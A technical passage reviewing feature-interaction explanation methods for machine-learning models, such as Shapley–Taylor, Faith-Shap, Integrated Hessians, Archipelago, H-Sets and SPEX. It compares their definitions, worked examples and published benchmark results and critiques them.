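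Most of these differences disappear when a model has no interactions among three or more features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all exactly recover the parts of a generalized additive model (a sum of functions that each use a few features), provided the explanation allows groups as large as those in the model. If the model has no interactions beyond pairs, all three give each pair its pure interaction and each feature the effect it has alone. The original index gives the same pair scores. Integrated Hessians does not recover these parts, since it assigns half of x₁x₂ to the single features.

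### Which contexts count most

The indices can even differ in the sign they give an interaction. Tsai and colleagues consider a task for 11 people in which one person alone achieves nothing. In larger groups, each person adds 1 and each pair subtracts 0.1 because of friction. The second difference for two people is 1.9 if nobody else is present, −1.1 if one other person is, and −0.1 if more are. Each pair scores +0.1 under Shapley–Taylor, 0 under the original index, and −0.09 under Faith-Shap.

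The signs differ because Shapley–Taylor gives 18% of its weight to the case where nobody else is present, while the original index gives it 10% and Faith-Shap less than 5%. Tsai and colleagues prefer Faith-Shap's answer because it matches the friction that pairs experience in most groups. Faith-Shap also gives each person an individual score of 0.95, which is close to what a person adds to a larger group and so helps to predict the output of larger groups. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, which is the right score for measuring what one person achieves alone.

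A single integral makes the weights easier to compare. Suppose that each of the other features is on independently with probability q, and average the second difference of i and j over all the resulting combinations. Each index is a weighted integral of this average as q runs from 0 to 1:

| Method | Weight at q | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | Equal everywhere |
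| Shapley–Taylor | 2(1 − q) | Few other features on |
| Faith-Shap | 6q(1 − q) | Half of them on |
| Shapley value applied to itself | −2q ln q | About 37% of them on |

The Shapley–Taylor index gets its name from its weight, which also appears in the remainder term of a Taylor series. The last row shows the weight that Integrated Hessians uses for an unordered pair, and this weight adds up to ½ instead of 1.

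### Is Shapley–Taylor an approximation of Integrated Hessians?

The Shapley–Taylor index for pairs and Integrated Hessians can give different scores even when both are computed exactly. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Shapley–Taylor gives 0 to each feature and 1 to the pair, while Integrated Hessians gives ¼ to each feature and ½ to the pair. Four model outputs determine the Shapley–Taylor scores exactly, so more sampling would not reduce the difference. Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Hessians as the unique second-order method consistent with the axioms of Integrated Gradients. They also describe Shapley–Taylor as an approximation of it that samples combinations of features, which this example contradicts.

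Applying the Shapley value to itself gives the on-off counterpart of Integrated Hessians. The two methods agree on x₁x₂ and on every other polynomial in which no feature has a power above one. For other smooth models, the repeated Shapley value approaches Integrated Hessians as each feature moves in smaller and smaller steps, just as the Shapley value approaches Integrated Gradients.

The claim that Integrated Hessians is unique also needs qualifying, because the repeated Shapley value satisfies the same axioms. Integrated Hessians becomes unique if we also require the method to be Integrated Gradients applied to its own output, but this requirement is the definition of Integrated Hessians.

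### Corners and paths

On-off methods use only the corner points, so they give x₁x₂ and x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ identical scores at (1, 1). But if x₁ falls by 10%, the output of x₁x₂ falls to 0.9, while that of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ falls to about 0.00003. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that Shapley values therefore give no information about the gradient or the model's behavior near the input.

Gradient methods do respond to the difference, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider an advantage. But for the pair, this makes the result worse, as the Integrated Hessians score drops from 0.5 to 0.02.

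Path methods also depend on how the data express a feature. Suppose that a model computes x₁x₂², where x₂ is the side of a square. If the data contained the area z = x₂² instead, x₁z would give the same predictions. Integrated Hessians assigns 4/9 of the output to the pair when the model uses x₂ and ½ when it uses z, because a straight path in (x₁, x₂) is curved in (x₁, z). All the on-off scores stay the same because the model's outputs at the corners do not change.

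The two approaches also suit different models. A decision tree's output is flat except at sudden jumps, so its gradients are zero almost everywhere and Integrated Hessians cannot detect interactions. On-off methods need only a model's outputs, so they work on trees and on models whose weights are unavailable. They also let the user choose how to represent an absent feature. Tsai and colleagues deleted words from film reviews, while Dhamdhere and colleagues set word embeddings to zero in one model and replaced house features with their averages in another.

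The freedom to choose f(T) can bring correlation between features back into the scores. One common definition of f(T) is the model's average output over all data that share the input's values for the features in T. If the model is x₁ + x₂ and its two features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, then knowing x₁ alone gives an expected output of (1 + ρ)x₁, and knowing x₂ alone gives (1 + ρ)x₂. The pure interaction is therefore −ρ(x₁ + x₂), which is generally non-zero when ρ is not 0, even though the model only adds its inputs. Replacing absent features without regard to the correlation gives zero, which is the correct score if it is meant to measure interaction in the model.

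### Aumann-SHAP

A method can calculate the size of an interaction from the corners and use the path only to divide it. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) does this for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to reach a different decision. The baseline is the original input, such as a rejected loan application, and the end point is a changed version that the model accepts.

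The method first computes the pure interaction of each group of changed features. To divide that interaction among the group's features, it cuts each feature's change into m equal steps and treats the steps as players. The value of a set of steps is the pure interaction when each feature has moved only by its steps in the set. Each feature's share is the sum of its steps' Shapley values.

With m = 1, this gives the equal split of the ordinary Shapley value. As m grows, the shares approach the Integrated Gradients scores of the pure interaction. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), the share of x₁ is ⅓ + 1/(6m), which is ½ with one step, 0.417 with two and 0.337 with fifty. For two features, the limits, here ⅓ for x₁ and ⅔ for x₂, equal the two influences in the Meta-IG method of Baniecki and colleagues.

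Aumann-SHAP uses no derivatives, so it also works on tree-based models. The computation stays manageable for small groups of features because the model's output depends only on how many steps have been applied to each feature. With m steps per feature, a group of k features requires computing (m + 1)ᵏ model outputs, or 121 for a pair with ten steps each.

Belahcen and Mussard compared this division with the equal split on 138 loan applications, and the two rules ranked the features differently in 17 of them (12.3%). This rate measures only how often the rules disagree, although they call it a measure of faithfulness. They also changed one handwritten 1 into a 7 pixel by pixel, in order of importance. The classifier's probability of a 7 reached 50% after four pixels with Aumann-SHAP and five with the equal split, which is little evidence for either rule.

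The intermediate steps also have to be meaningful. In one loan application, Aumann-SHAP divided the interaction between checking account and credit history into 0.114 and 0.018, whereas an equal split would give 0.066 to each. For categories with no values in between, Belahcen and Mussard interpolate between the outputs at the end points. If both features are categories, this interpolation always produces the equal split, so the unequal shares above require numerical steps for at least one feature. Those shares then depend on how the model responds to values between the recorded ones.

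### Estimating the scores

Computing an on-off index exactly takes 2ᵈ evaluations of a model with d features, one for each combination of features, but far fewer are enough if only small groups of features interact. If a model has 100 features and at most three interact at once, every score can be computed from its outputs for the 166,751 groups of three or fewer features.

Otherwise, the scores must be estimated. The simplest way is to sample random orders of the features and average the second differences, which takes up to four evaluations for each pair in each order. Faith-Shap's definition suggests a more efficient way, which is to sample combinations of features and fit all the scores in a single regression, so that every output contributes to every score.

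Tsai and colleagues compared the two approaches on film reviews of 15 words, with the language model BERT as the classifier, and on bank marketing data with 17 features and a tree-based model. They counted the evaluations needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001:

| Index and estimator | Film reviews | Bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, random orders | 3,960 | 10,422 |
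| Shapley–Taylor, random orders | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Faith-Shap, regression | 887 | 894 |

The regression needed less than 3% of all possible combinations for the reviews and less than 1% for the bank data. But the comparison changes both the index and the estimator, so it does not show that Faith-Shap itself is easier to estimate.

The other indices can reuse outputs as well. A pair's score is a weighted sum of model outputs in which each f(S) appears once. The weight is positive if S contains both features of the pair or neither, and negative if it contains exactly one. Its size depends on how many other features are in S. One evaluation can therefore update the scores of all pairs. SHAP-IQ, which Fabian Fumagalli and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples combinations of features and estimates these weighted sums for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

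For long inputs, Dhamdhere and colleagues selected a few influential features with Integrated Gradients and computed exact Shapley–Taylor scores only for those. This can discard features that interact. In the exclusive-or model at (1, 1), both features have an Integrated Gradients score of zero, so the filter could remove them before their interaction score is computed.

The shapiq library includes estimators for all four kinds of index, and Bordt and von Luxburg provide a smaller package, nshap. For tree ensembles, the SHAP package computes exact pairwise scores without going through all combinations of features. It returns a symmetric table of 2-Shapley values, with each pair's score split equally between two entries, so the sum of the two entries is what should be compared with the pair scores above.

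## How are interactions among larger groups found?

In "not very bad", "very" strengthens "bad" and "not" reverses both, so part of the effect comes from all three words together. A method that scores only pairs has to divide that part among the three pairs, even though no pair produces it alone. Pairs are even less suitable for images, because two pixels rarely mean anything and an ear or a wheel is made up of hundreds of pixels.

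Some pairwise methods extend to larger groups. Faith-Shap and the Shapley–Taylor index can score triples, as can applying IG a third time. But a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five, so no method can score every group. Practical methods either build groups from pairs that interact strongly or assume that few groups matter and search for those directly.

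### Archipelago: merging pairs into islands

The framework of Tsang and colleagues, Archipelago, separates finding interactions from scoring them. Its detector, ArchDetect, measures the second difference Δᵢⱼ of each pair in only two contexts, with all other features on and with all of them off. It squares the two values and averages them:

strength of {i, j} = ½ · [ Δᵢⱼ(all others on)² + Δᵢⱼ(all others off)² ]

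Averaging over every combination of the other features would require more than 260,000 contexts per pair for a text of 20 words. With two contexts, all the pairs together take 422 model calls, because different pairs share most of the outputs. ArchDetect squares the second differences, which prevents those of opposite sign from cancelling. In the majority vote of three features, the second differences cancel in the Shapley interaction index, but ArchDetect gives every pair a strength of 1.

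The next step keeps the strongest pairs and merges any that share a feature. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, each pair has a second difference of 1 when the third feature is on and 0 when it is off. All three pairs therefore have a strength of ½ and merge into the group {1, 2, 3}. Merging is justified because a function with an interaction among three features also has an interaction in every pair of them.

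Features merged into one group may not all interact with each other. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, features 1 and 3 do not interact, but both interact with feature 2, so merging puts all three in one group. If the user keeps too many pairs, merging can put every word of a sentence in one group. Tsang and colleagues kept the top three pairs for their sentence examples and the top five for images, and they suggest a slider so that users can watch groups form as the threshold changes.

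ArchDetect can also miss an interaction that needs some features on and others off. Suppose a model responds only when features 1, 2 and 3 are on and features 4, 5 and 6 are off. ArchDetect tests only inputs that differ from all-on or all-off in at most two features, so the model never responds and every pair gets a strength of zero. Tsang and colleagues assume that such interactions don't occur, reasoning that a blank token or a black patch has no meaning for other features to combine with. This assumption is plausible for a neutral baseline, but less so if the baseline is another real input.

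They tested the assumption by adding random contexts to the average and checking whether the list of top pairs changed. The list soon stabilised for both the language model BERT and an image classifier. This supports the assumption less than it seems to, because each new context has a smaller weight in the average, so the list would stabilise anyway.

### What an island's score measures

ArchAttribute, the scoring half of Archipelago, switches on one group I and leaves everything else at the baseline:

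φ(I) = f(only I on) − f(baseline)

If the groups do not interact, these scores add up to the whole change in output. For x₁x₂ + x₃, the group {1, 2} gets x₁x₂ and feature 3 gets x₃, the division Tsang and colleagues want any method to produce. The scores may not add up to the whole change when the threshold leaves out a real interaction. If only the pair {1, 2} passes the threshold in x₁x₂x₃, the groups {1, 2} and {3} both score zero, although the output is 1.

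This score, φ(I), measures the total contribution of group I, not its non-additivity. If the groups do not interact, φ(I) equals the group Shapley value, which is the Shapley value of I when the whole group counts as one player. If they do interact, φ(I) is only the effect of switching I on first, while the group Shapley value averages this effect over all orders. In the example with groups {1, 2} and {3}, each group has a Shapley value of ½.

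A large φ(I) is not evidence that the members of a group interact. The model x₁ + x₂, for example, has no interaction but gives the group {1, 2} a score of 2 at (1, 1). This is why Archipelago needs a separate detector. To tell whether a phrase pushes a review's rating up or down, a reader needs the total, φ(I), because two negative words such as "bad" and "awful" can have a positive interaction. Non-additivity shows whether the model treats the two words as a unit, or how far one makes the other redundant.

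The distinction also explains the results of an experiment that appears to strongly favour ArchAttribute. Tsang and colleagues compared each method's scores for phrases in film reviews with people's ratings of the same phrases on a five-point scale from negative to positive. Among the highest and lowest tenths of each method's scores, the correlation with the ratings was 0.84 for ArchAttribute, 0.74 for summed IG scores, 0.29 for Shapley–Taylor and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. People had rated the sentiment of the whole phrase, which is a total effect. Shapley–Taylor and Integrated Hessians measure something else, so they were unlikely to match the ratings well. Summed IG scores also measure a total effect, so they came second of these four even though IG has no interaction scores.

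A total effect measured against a blank background also ignores the rest of the sentence. In "not very bad", ArchAttribute scores "very bad" with "not" removed, so the phrase gets a negative score even if it helps make the full sentence positive. Tsang and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a phrase's score then carries over to other sentences. It is a drawback for explaining a particular prediction, unless the detector has grouped "not" with "very bad".

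### Slopes in the direction of a group

Sandipan Sikdar, Parantapa Bhattacharya and Kieran Heese introduced Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG) in 2021 to score groups of words with gradients. IDG uses the model's slope as all features in a group T move together towards their input values. Let a be the vector that holds xᵢ − x′ᵢ for the features in T and zeros elsewhere. The version in *H-Sets*, which adapts the method to images, is

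IDG(T) = ∫₀¹ | ∇f( x′ + α(x − x′) ) · a / ‖a‖ | dα

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The path is the same straight line that IG uses. The method treats each IDG(T) as a Harsanyi dividend, another name for a pure effect, and a group's value is the sum of the dividends of its subsets. None of the terms is negative, so adding words to a group can never lower its value. The value therefore expresses how much a group matters, without a direction: "not bad" always scores at least as high as "bad".

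These dividends are not pure effects in the sense of the Möbius transform. If the slope towards the group keeps the same sign along the path, IDG(T) is the absolute value of the sum of the members' IG scores, divided by ‖a‖. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 both give ½ for each single feature and 0.71 for the pair, although the product is purely an interaction and the average contains none. Directional gradients can rank groups by influence, but another method is needed to establish that a group's members interact.

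### H-Sets: interacting pixels

H-Sets uses the Hessian to find larger groups of interacting features in images. An image-segmentation model, Segment Anything, first divides the image into regions. Within a region, the Hessian search starts from the pixel with the highest integrated gradients (IG) score and spreads to pixels whose mixed derivative exceeds a threshold. By default, H-Sets produces five groups of at most 2,000 pixel values each, or 3,000 for the bird photographs in the CUB dataset. It then computes a directional-gradient score for each group to produce the final map of the image.

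*H-Sets* describes second derivatives as unreliable scores where the network's output is flat, so it uses the Hessian only to choose pixels. But flatness can also make the detector miss an interaction, because it evaluates the Hessian only at the input. The threshold also applies to the signed derivative, so a strong negative interaction between pixels, such as those in two redundant parts of an object, never causes them to be grouped.

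The scoring step has a problem too, because the groups' scores can add up to more than f(x) − f(x′), which *H-Sets* states is the maximum. In the average of two features, the subsets {1}, {2} and {1, 2} contribute ½ + ½ + 0.71 = 1.71, while the output rises by only 1. The scores can be used to rank regions, but they do not divide up the output.

To test the maps, *H-Sets* removed the highest-scoring pixels step by step, filled the gaps with a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels, and measured how far the classifier's performance fell. A higher number means a larger fall, and so a better choice of pixels. These are the results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, together with those of DeepLIFT, a single-feature method from the paper's supplement:

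| Network | IG | Archipelago | H-Sets | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

H-Sets beat IG and Archipelago on all four networks, but DeepLIFT, which doesn't account for interactions, beat H-Sets on two of them. On the bird photographs, H-Sets scored 0.60 to 0.65, and IG was at most 0.05 lower. Archipelago's scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.55.

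It is hard to tell how much of the advantage over IG comes from interactions. Starting from random pixels instead of those with high IG scores lowered the result for ResNet101 from 0.26 to 0.17, below plain IG. Changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference on MobileNetV3. *H-Sets* interprets this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the exact Hessian values matter little once the search has a good starting point. The natural comparison would be a version that grows regions without the Hessian.

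The paper also reports that its maps are sparser than those of IG, with a Gini index of 0.94 to 0.98 on ImageNet against 0.60 to 0.81. The index is near 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the score. The cap on group size largely explains this difference. Five groups of 2,000 values cover at most 6.6% of the 150,528 inputs in a picture, so the index would be 0.93 even if the covered values had equal scores. The same calculation gives 0.99 for groups of 250 and 0.83 for groups of 5,000, close to the measured 0.99 and 0.85.

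Archipelago is faster than H-Sets because it works on patches of the image instead of pixels. For an ImageNet picture, Archipelago took 8 to 14 seconds and H-Sets took 16 to 46. For a bird photograph, Archipelago took 6 to 13 seconds and H-Sets took 17 to 31.

### SPEX: searching for a few strong groups

Long texts need a different approach because even the pairs become too numerous. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) present Spectral Explainer, which searches for groups of up to about five words without listing the candidates. It needs only a language model's outputs for copies of the text in which a mask token replaces some of the words. It assumes that few groups have a strong effect (sparsity) and that those groups are small.

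SPEX describes the model with a Fourier transform instead of the Möbius transform. If S is the set of words left in the text, then

f(S) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|

with one coefficient F(T) for each group T. The factor after F(T) is +1 if an even number of the group's words are present and −1 if an odd number are. The product x₁x₂, for example, has four coefficients, all of size ¼: one each for the empty group, the two single features and the pair. Its Möbius transform has a single non-zero effect and is easier to read, but small errors in the model's outputs can grow large in it, because a pure effect adds and subtracts many outputs. A Fourier coefficient averages them. Once SPEX has the coefficients, fixed formulas convert them into pure effects, Shapley values or any of the Shapley interaction indices.

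With 1,000 words there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, so SPEX measures sums of them instead of each one separately. It picks 256 masks with a particular algebraic structure and transforms the model's outputs for those masks into 256 numbers. Each number is the sum of the coefficients of an enormous number of groups. But if nearly all coefficients are close to zero, many of these sums contain only one coefficient that isn't.

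To identify the group behind such a sum, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a chosen set of words flipped, so that masked words become visible and visible words become masked. The sum changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the flipped words. For the group {2, 5}, flipping word 2 alone reverses the sign, and flipping both words leaves it unchanged. A series of flips therefore produces a string of signs that identifies the group. SPEX takes the flips from a BCH code, a type of code that corrects errors in digital messages, so it can still identify the group when the small coefficients in the sum reverse a few signs. The code's settings limit SPEX to groups of up to about five words.

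SPEX does all this with three different bundlings. When it decodes a group in one of them, it subtracts that group's coefficient from the other two, which may isolate another strong coefficient there. It repeats this until it finds no new groups.

The number of runs SPEX uses grows slowly with the length of the text. At the standard setting, it is 27,648 for 37 to 92 features and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 features. SPEX is unsuitable for very short inputs because its formula gives more runs than there are possible masks. With 11 features, for example, it gives 16,128 runs, but only 2,048 masks are possible.

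### How well SPEX reproduces the model

Kang and colleagues use the coefficients to predict the model's output for 10,000 new random masks. Faithfulness is the R² of these predictions, the share of the variation in output that they account for. The features are words in the film reviews and in DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions. In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, they are whole sentences. The column for all pairs gives the result for Faith-Banzhaf, which is related to Faith-Shap but weights all combinations equally.

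| Data | Features | Model runs | SPEX | All pairs | Best single-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | – | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | – | 0.59 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
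| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | – | 0.53 |

Listing all pairs works about as well as SPEX on texts short enough to allow it. SPEX has the advantage of also running on longer texts, where Kang and colleagues could compare it only with single-feature methods. For the longest reviews, it found 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words, and these explained 71% of the variation.

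On the question-answering tasks, much of the model's behaviour remains unexplained. The test masks also hide each word with a probability of one half, so a 1,000-word review almost always loses between 450 and 550 words. A high R² therefore means that SPEX predicts the model's response to texts with about half their words hidden. These are very different from the original text, which the user wants explained.

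For HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. The ten strongest groups from SPEX contained more of these sentences than the groups from other methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are a flat list, whereas SPEX returns combinations. Ten groups of one correct sentence each would get a perfect score, so the test measures whether a method finds relevant sentences, not whether it combines them correctly.

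Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more direct check in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, a later account of the method. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered correctly only 8% of the time. Single-feature scores attributed the errors mostly to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. SPEX found a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", and replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the errors. This is good evidence that the words matter jointly, though replacing four other words would be a useful control.

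### ProxySPEX: groups that contain smaller groups

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by adding a third assumption, called hierarchy. If a group has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. A search can then go from single words to pairs to triples.

They tested this assumption on 20 inputs from two tasks, rating film reviews and matching images to captions. They listed the groups with the strongest coefficients, removed one member at a time from each, and counted how often the remaining group was also on the list. The average was above 80%. This slightly overstates the support for the assumption, because a single word always passes when the empty group is on the list.

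A function can be hierarchical in this sense even if the smaller groups don't interact by themselves. In x₁x₂x₃, no pair has a pure effect, but all eight Fourier coefficients have the same size, ⅛, so the function is perfectly hierarchical. An exclusive-or of several features is the opposite case, with a coefficient for the full group but none for groups of intermediate size.

ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. A tree that splits first on "never" and then on "fails" represents the pair, and a further split below them adds a third word, so trees learn hierarchical functions easily. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients exactly from the trees. At each split, the average of the two branches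 gives the coefficients of groups without the splitting word, and half their difference gives the coefficients of groups with it. Keeping about 200 coefficients preserves nearly all of the accuracy.

For n features, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n masks, which is about 6,900 to 27,700 for a text of 400 words. They tested reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 features in total. ProxySPEX was 15 to 25% more faithful on average than LASSO, a linear model without interactions, and matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster than SPEX on the reviews and five times faster on the images, because its trees also take time to train.

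The same experiments qualify the earlier results for SPEX. Even with the largest number of masks, the film reviews were the only one of the four tasks on which removing the words or sentences SPEX selected changed the output more than removing those LASSO selected.

### When few groups do not suffice

SPEX depends on strong coefficients landing in separate sums. If 100 of them fall at random into 256 sums, about 68% have a sum to themselves. With 1,000 strong coefficients, only about 2% do. When several share a sum, the mixture of their signs matches no single group, so the decoder finds nothing or returns the wrong group. Subtracting correctly decoded coefficients can isolate others, but in this case there are few to subtract. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail without sparsity.

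A model can follow a simple rule and still fail this condition. If the output is 1 only when ten particular words are all present, the Möbius transform has one non-zero effect, but the Fourier transform has 1,024 coefficients of equal size. Many of these are for groups of more than five words, which exceed the code's limit.

ProxySPEX does not have to separate coefficients in this way, but it has trouble when hierarchy is missing. Its trees performed poorly when Butler, Agarwal and colleagues simulated functions with ten random groups of five features and no effects from any smaller group. A tree chooses one split at a time, and in such a function, splitting on one feature in a group brings no improvement until the tree has also split on the other four.

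In both cases, the problem shows up as a low R² on predictions for new masks, but only if someone checks R² for that specific input. A high average R² over a dataset does not guarantee a high R² for a particular text.

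## How well do these methods find interactions that are known to be there?

Nobody has a list of the true interactions in a typical trained network, so pairwise explanations are hard to check. The interactions in the training data are an unreliable substitute because a network can predict well without learning them. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and the target is their product. Then x₁x₂ and (x₁² + x₂²)/2 make the same predictions on this data, but only x₁x₂ contains an interaction.

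One way to know which interactions a model contains is to build it by hand. Another is to train a network on data generated by a known rule until it makes almost no errors, then assume it has learned the rule. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, call such a network a "grey box". The assumption is safest when the features vary independently and the explanation method evaluates the network only on inputs like those in the training data.

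### Removing interactions and retraining

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with ten independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. They picked 20 of the 45 possible pairs at random and set the label to

y = Σ αᵢⱼ · g(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over the 20 pairs

with random coefficients αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. They repeated the experiment for five choices of g: the product of the two features, the larger of the two, the smaller of the two, tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ) and cos(xᵢ + xⱼ). A network with three layers of 64 ReLU units learned the label with a correlation above 0.99.

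The test adapts Remove and Retrain, a benchmark for single-feature scores that Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. Remove and Retrain deletes the features a method ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how far its performance falls. Deleting both features of a pair would remove their individual effects as well as their interaction. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄ at an input of all ones, for example, deleting features 1 and 2 lowers the output most, although the only interaction is between 3 and 4.

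Janizek and colleagues therefore changed the label instead of the features. For each example, they multiplied the highest-ranked pair's term in the label by random noise with mean zero. They retrained the network five times, measured its error on held-out data, and moved on to the next pair. The faster the error grows, the better the method's ranking.

They compared IH with the two Shapley indices (the original index and Shapley–Taylor), Archipelago's detector ArchDetect, and three other methods. The input Hessian uses the mixed derivatives only at the input, not along a path. Contextual decomposition, which James Murdoch and colleagues introduced in 2018 for recurrent networks, splits each layer's activations into a part due to the chosen features and a remainder, and carries both parts forward to the output. Neural Interaction Detection uses a network's weights to detect interactions. Tsang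 (2020) explains in *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery* that a pair scores highly if a unit in the first layer has large weights on both features and strong connections onward to the output.

The error grew faster with IH than with ArchDetect and these three methods for all five functions, and about as fast as with the two Shapley indices. According to the paper's abstract, IH outperforms previous methods on existing benchmarks, but this is true only of the heuristic methods.

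The theory predicts this tie between IH and the Shapley indices for products. The label has no interactions beyond pairs, so with a baseline of zeros both indices give each pair its full αᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, while IH gives it half. Halving every score does not change the ranking, so this test cannot detect leakage.

The heuristic methods did worse partly because of how the test works. The test scores methods on whether they pick the pair whose term is largest in each example. Neural Interaction Detection can't do this because it gives one ranking for the whole network. The input Hessian can't either, since the mixed derivative of αᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ is αᵢⱼ at every input. The formula that Janizek and colleagues print for ArchDetect divides each second difference by the distances the two features moved, which again leaves only αᵢⱼ. Without that division, ArchDetect would rank products exactly as IH does. Tsang and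 colleagues set those distances to 1 in their own experiments on text and images.

Multiplying a whole term by noise also confuses interactions with individual effects again, unless the term is a product. For example, tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ) is 0.96 at both (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the noise has the same effect at both points. But relative to a baseline of zeros, the pure interaction is zero at (2, 0) and 0.96 − 0.76 − 0.76 = −0.56 at (1, 1). For four of the five functions, the benchmark therefore measures how well a method finds large terms, which may not be the terms with the strongest interactions.

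The plotted errors for the tanh label are far above 1, although the label as defined always lies between −1 and 1. A scaling step left out of the description could explain this, and it would not change how the methods rank.

### Scores from randomised networks

Janizek and colleagues also ran two sanity checks that Julius Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018 to catch explanations that do not depend on what a network has learned. The label was a weighted sum of the ten pairwise products of five independent features, with coefficients ranging in size from 1 to 10. A network with two hidden layers explained over 99% of the label's variance. Its IH scores had a rank correlation of 0 with the scores from a network with random weights, and also with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

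IH therefore responds to the learned function and not only to the inputs or the architecture. This is an easy requirement to meet for a method that consists of derivatives of the function. A method could pass both checks and still rank the feature pairs in the wrong order.

### Known formulas and rated phrases

Tsang and colleagues tested detectors on four functions of 40 features, with every feature at 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. One function adds up products and single features. The other three contain conditions on groups of features, such as "features 1 to 20 all have their input values", which contribute 1 when true and −1 when false. The results are AUC values, the probability that a random interacting pair ranks above a random non-interacting one, so 0.5 is chance:

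| Function | IH | ArchDetect | Shapley–Taylor | Shapley interaction index | Neural Interaction Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Two groups at input values | – | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| One group at input, one at baseline values | – | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| One group at input values, one mixed | – | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Integrated Hessians has only one result because the conditions in the test functions make the output jump, so there are no useful derivatives. ArchDetect's perfect scores are less impressive than they look because Tsang and colleagues chose the functions to suit the two contexts that ArchDetect examines.

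The Shapley indices score low because of sampling, not because of their definitions. A condition that requires 20 features all to have their input values is a pure interaction of magnitude 2 among those features. The exact Shapley interaction index gives each pair in the group 2/19, or about 0.11, and gives zero to pairs that do not interact, so an exact calculation would separate the pairs perfectly. But a pair's second difference is non-zero only when the other 18 features in its group all have their input values. Random samples can easily miss that case, so sampled indices can overlook interactions among many features.

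The comparison with human ratings of phrases tested total effects, not interactions. It was also uneven, because Tsang and colleagues could run IH only on pairs, while ArchAttribute could score phrases of any length. The Shapley–Taylor results also suggest that the ratings don't match what interaction scores measure. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings for single words, where they measure effects on the output rather than interactions, but 0.29 for phrases.

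A similar test on photographs checked whether the highest-scoring segments belonged to the object the classifier named. ArchAttribute reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for summed IG scores and 0.63 for Shapley–Taylor. This test also rewards total effects, because a segment can belong to the object without interacting with other segments. Tsang and colleagues listed IH as not applicable to this network.

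### Networks trained on formal languages

Jumelet and Zuidema did not have a competing method of their own to promote, though they tried new combinations of existing methods and baselines. They trained small recurrent networks to distinguish well-formed strings from strings with a small error, until the networks made no mistakes. In each language, the rule determines which symbols depend on each other:

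- In the identity language, the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random.
- In the bracket language, round and square brackets must be correctly nested, so each opening bracket has one closing partner.
- In the palindrome language, the second half mirrors the first, so each symbol has a partner in the other half.

For each symbol with a partner, they ranked its interaction scores with all the other symbols. The result is the partner's position in that ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Random interaction scores give an average result of about 0.5.

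They also tested RoBERTa, a language model, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Here, a word's partner is its parent in a grammatical analysis, such as the verb that an object belongs to. The table includes group ablation, which measures how much the output changes when both symbols are removed at once:

| Task | Baseline | IH | Shapley–Taylor | Group ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
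| Identity | Zeros | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Identity | Well-formed strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity | Corrupted strings | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
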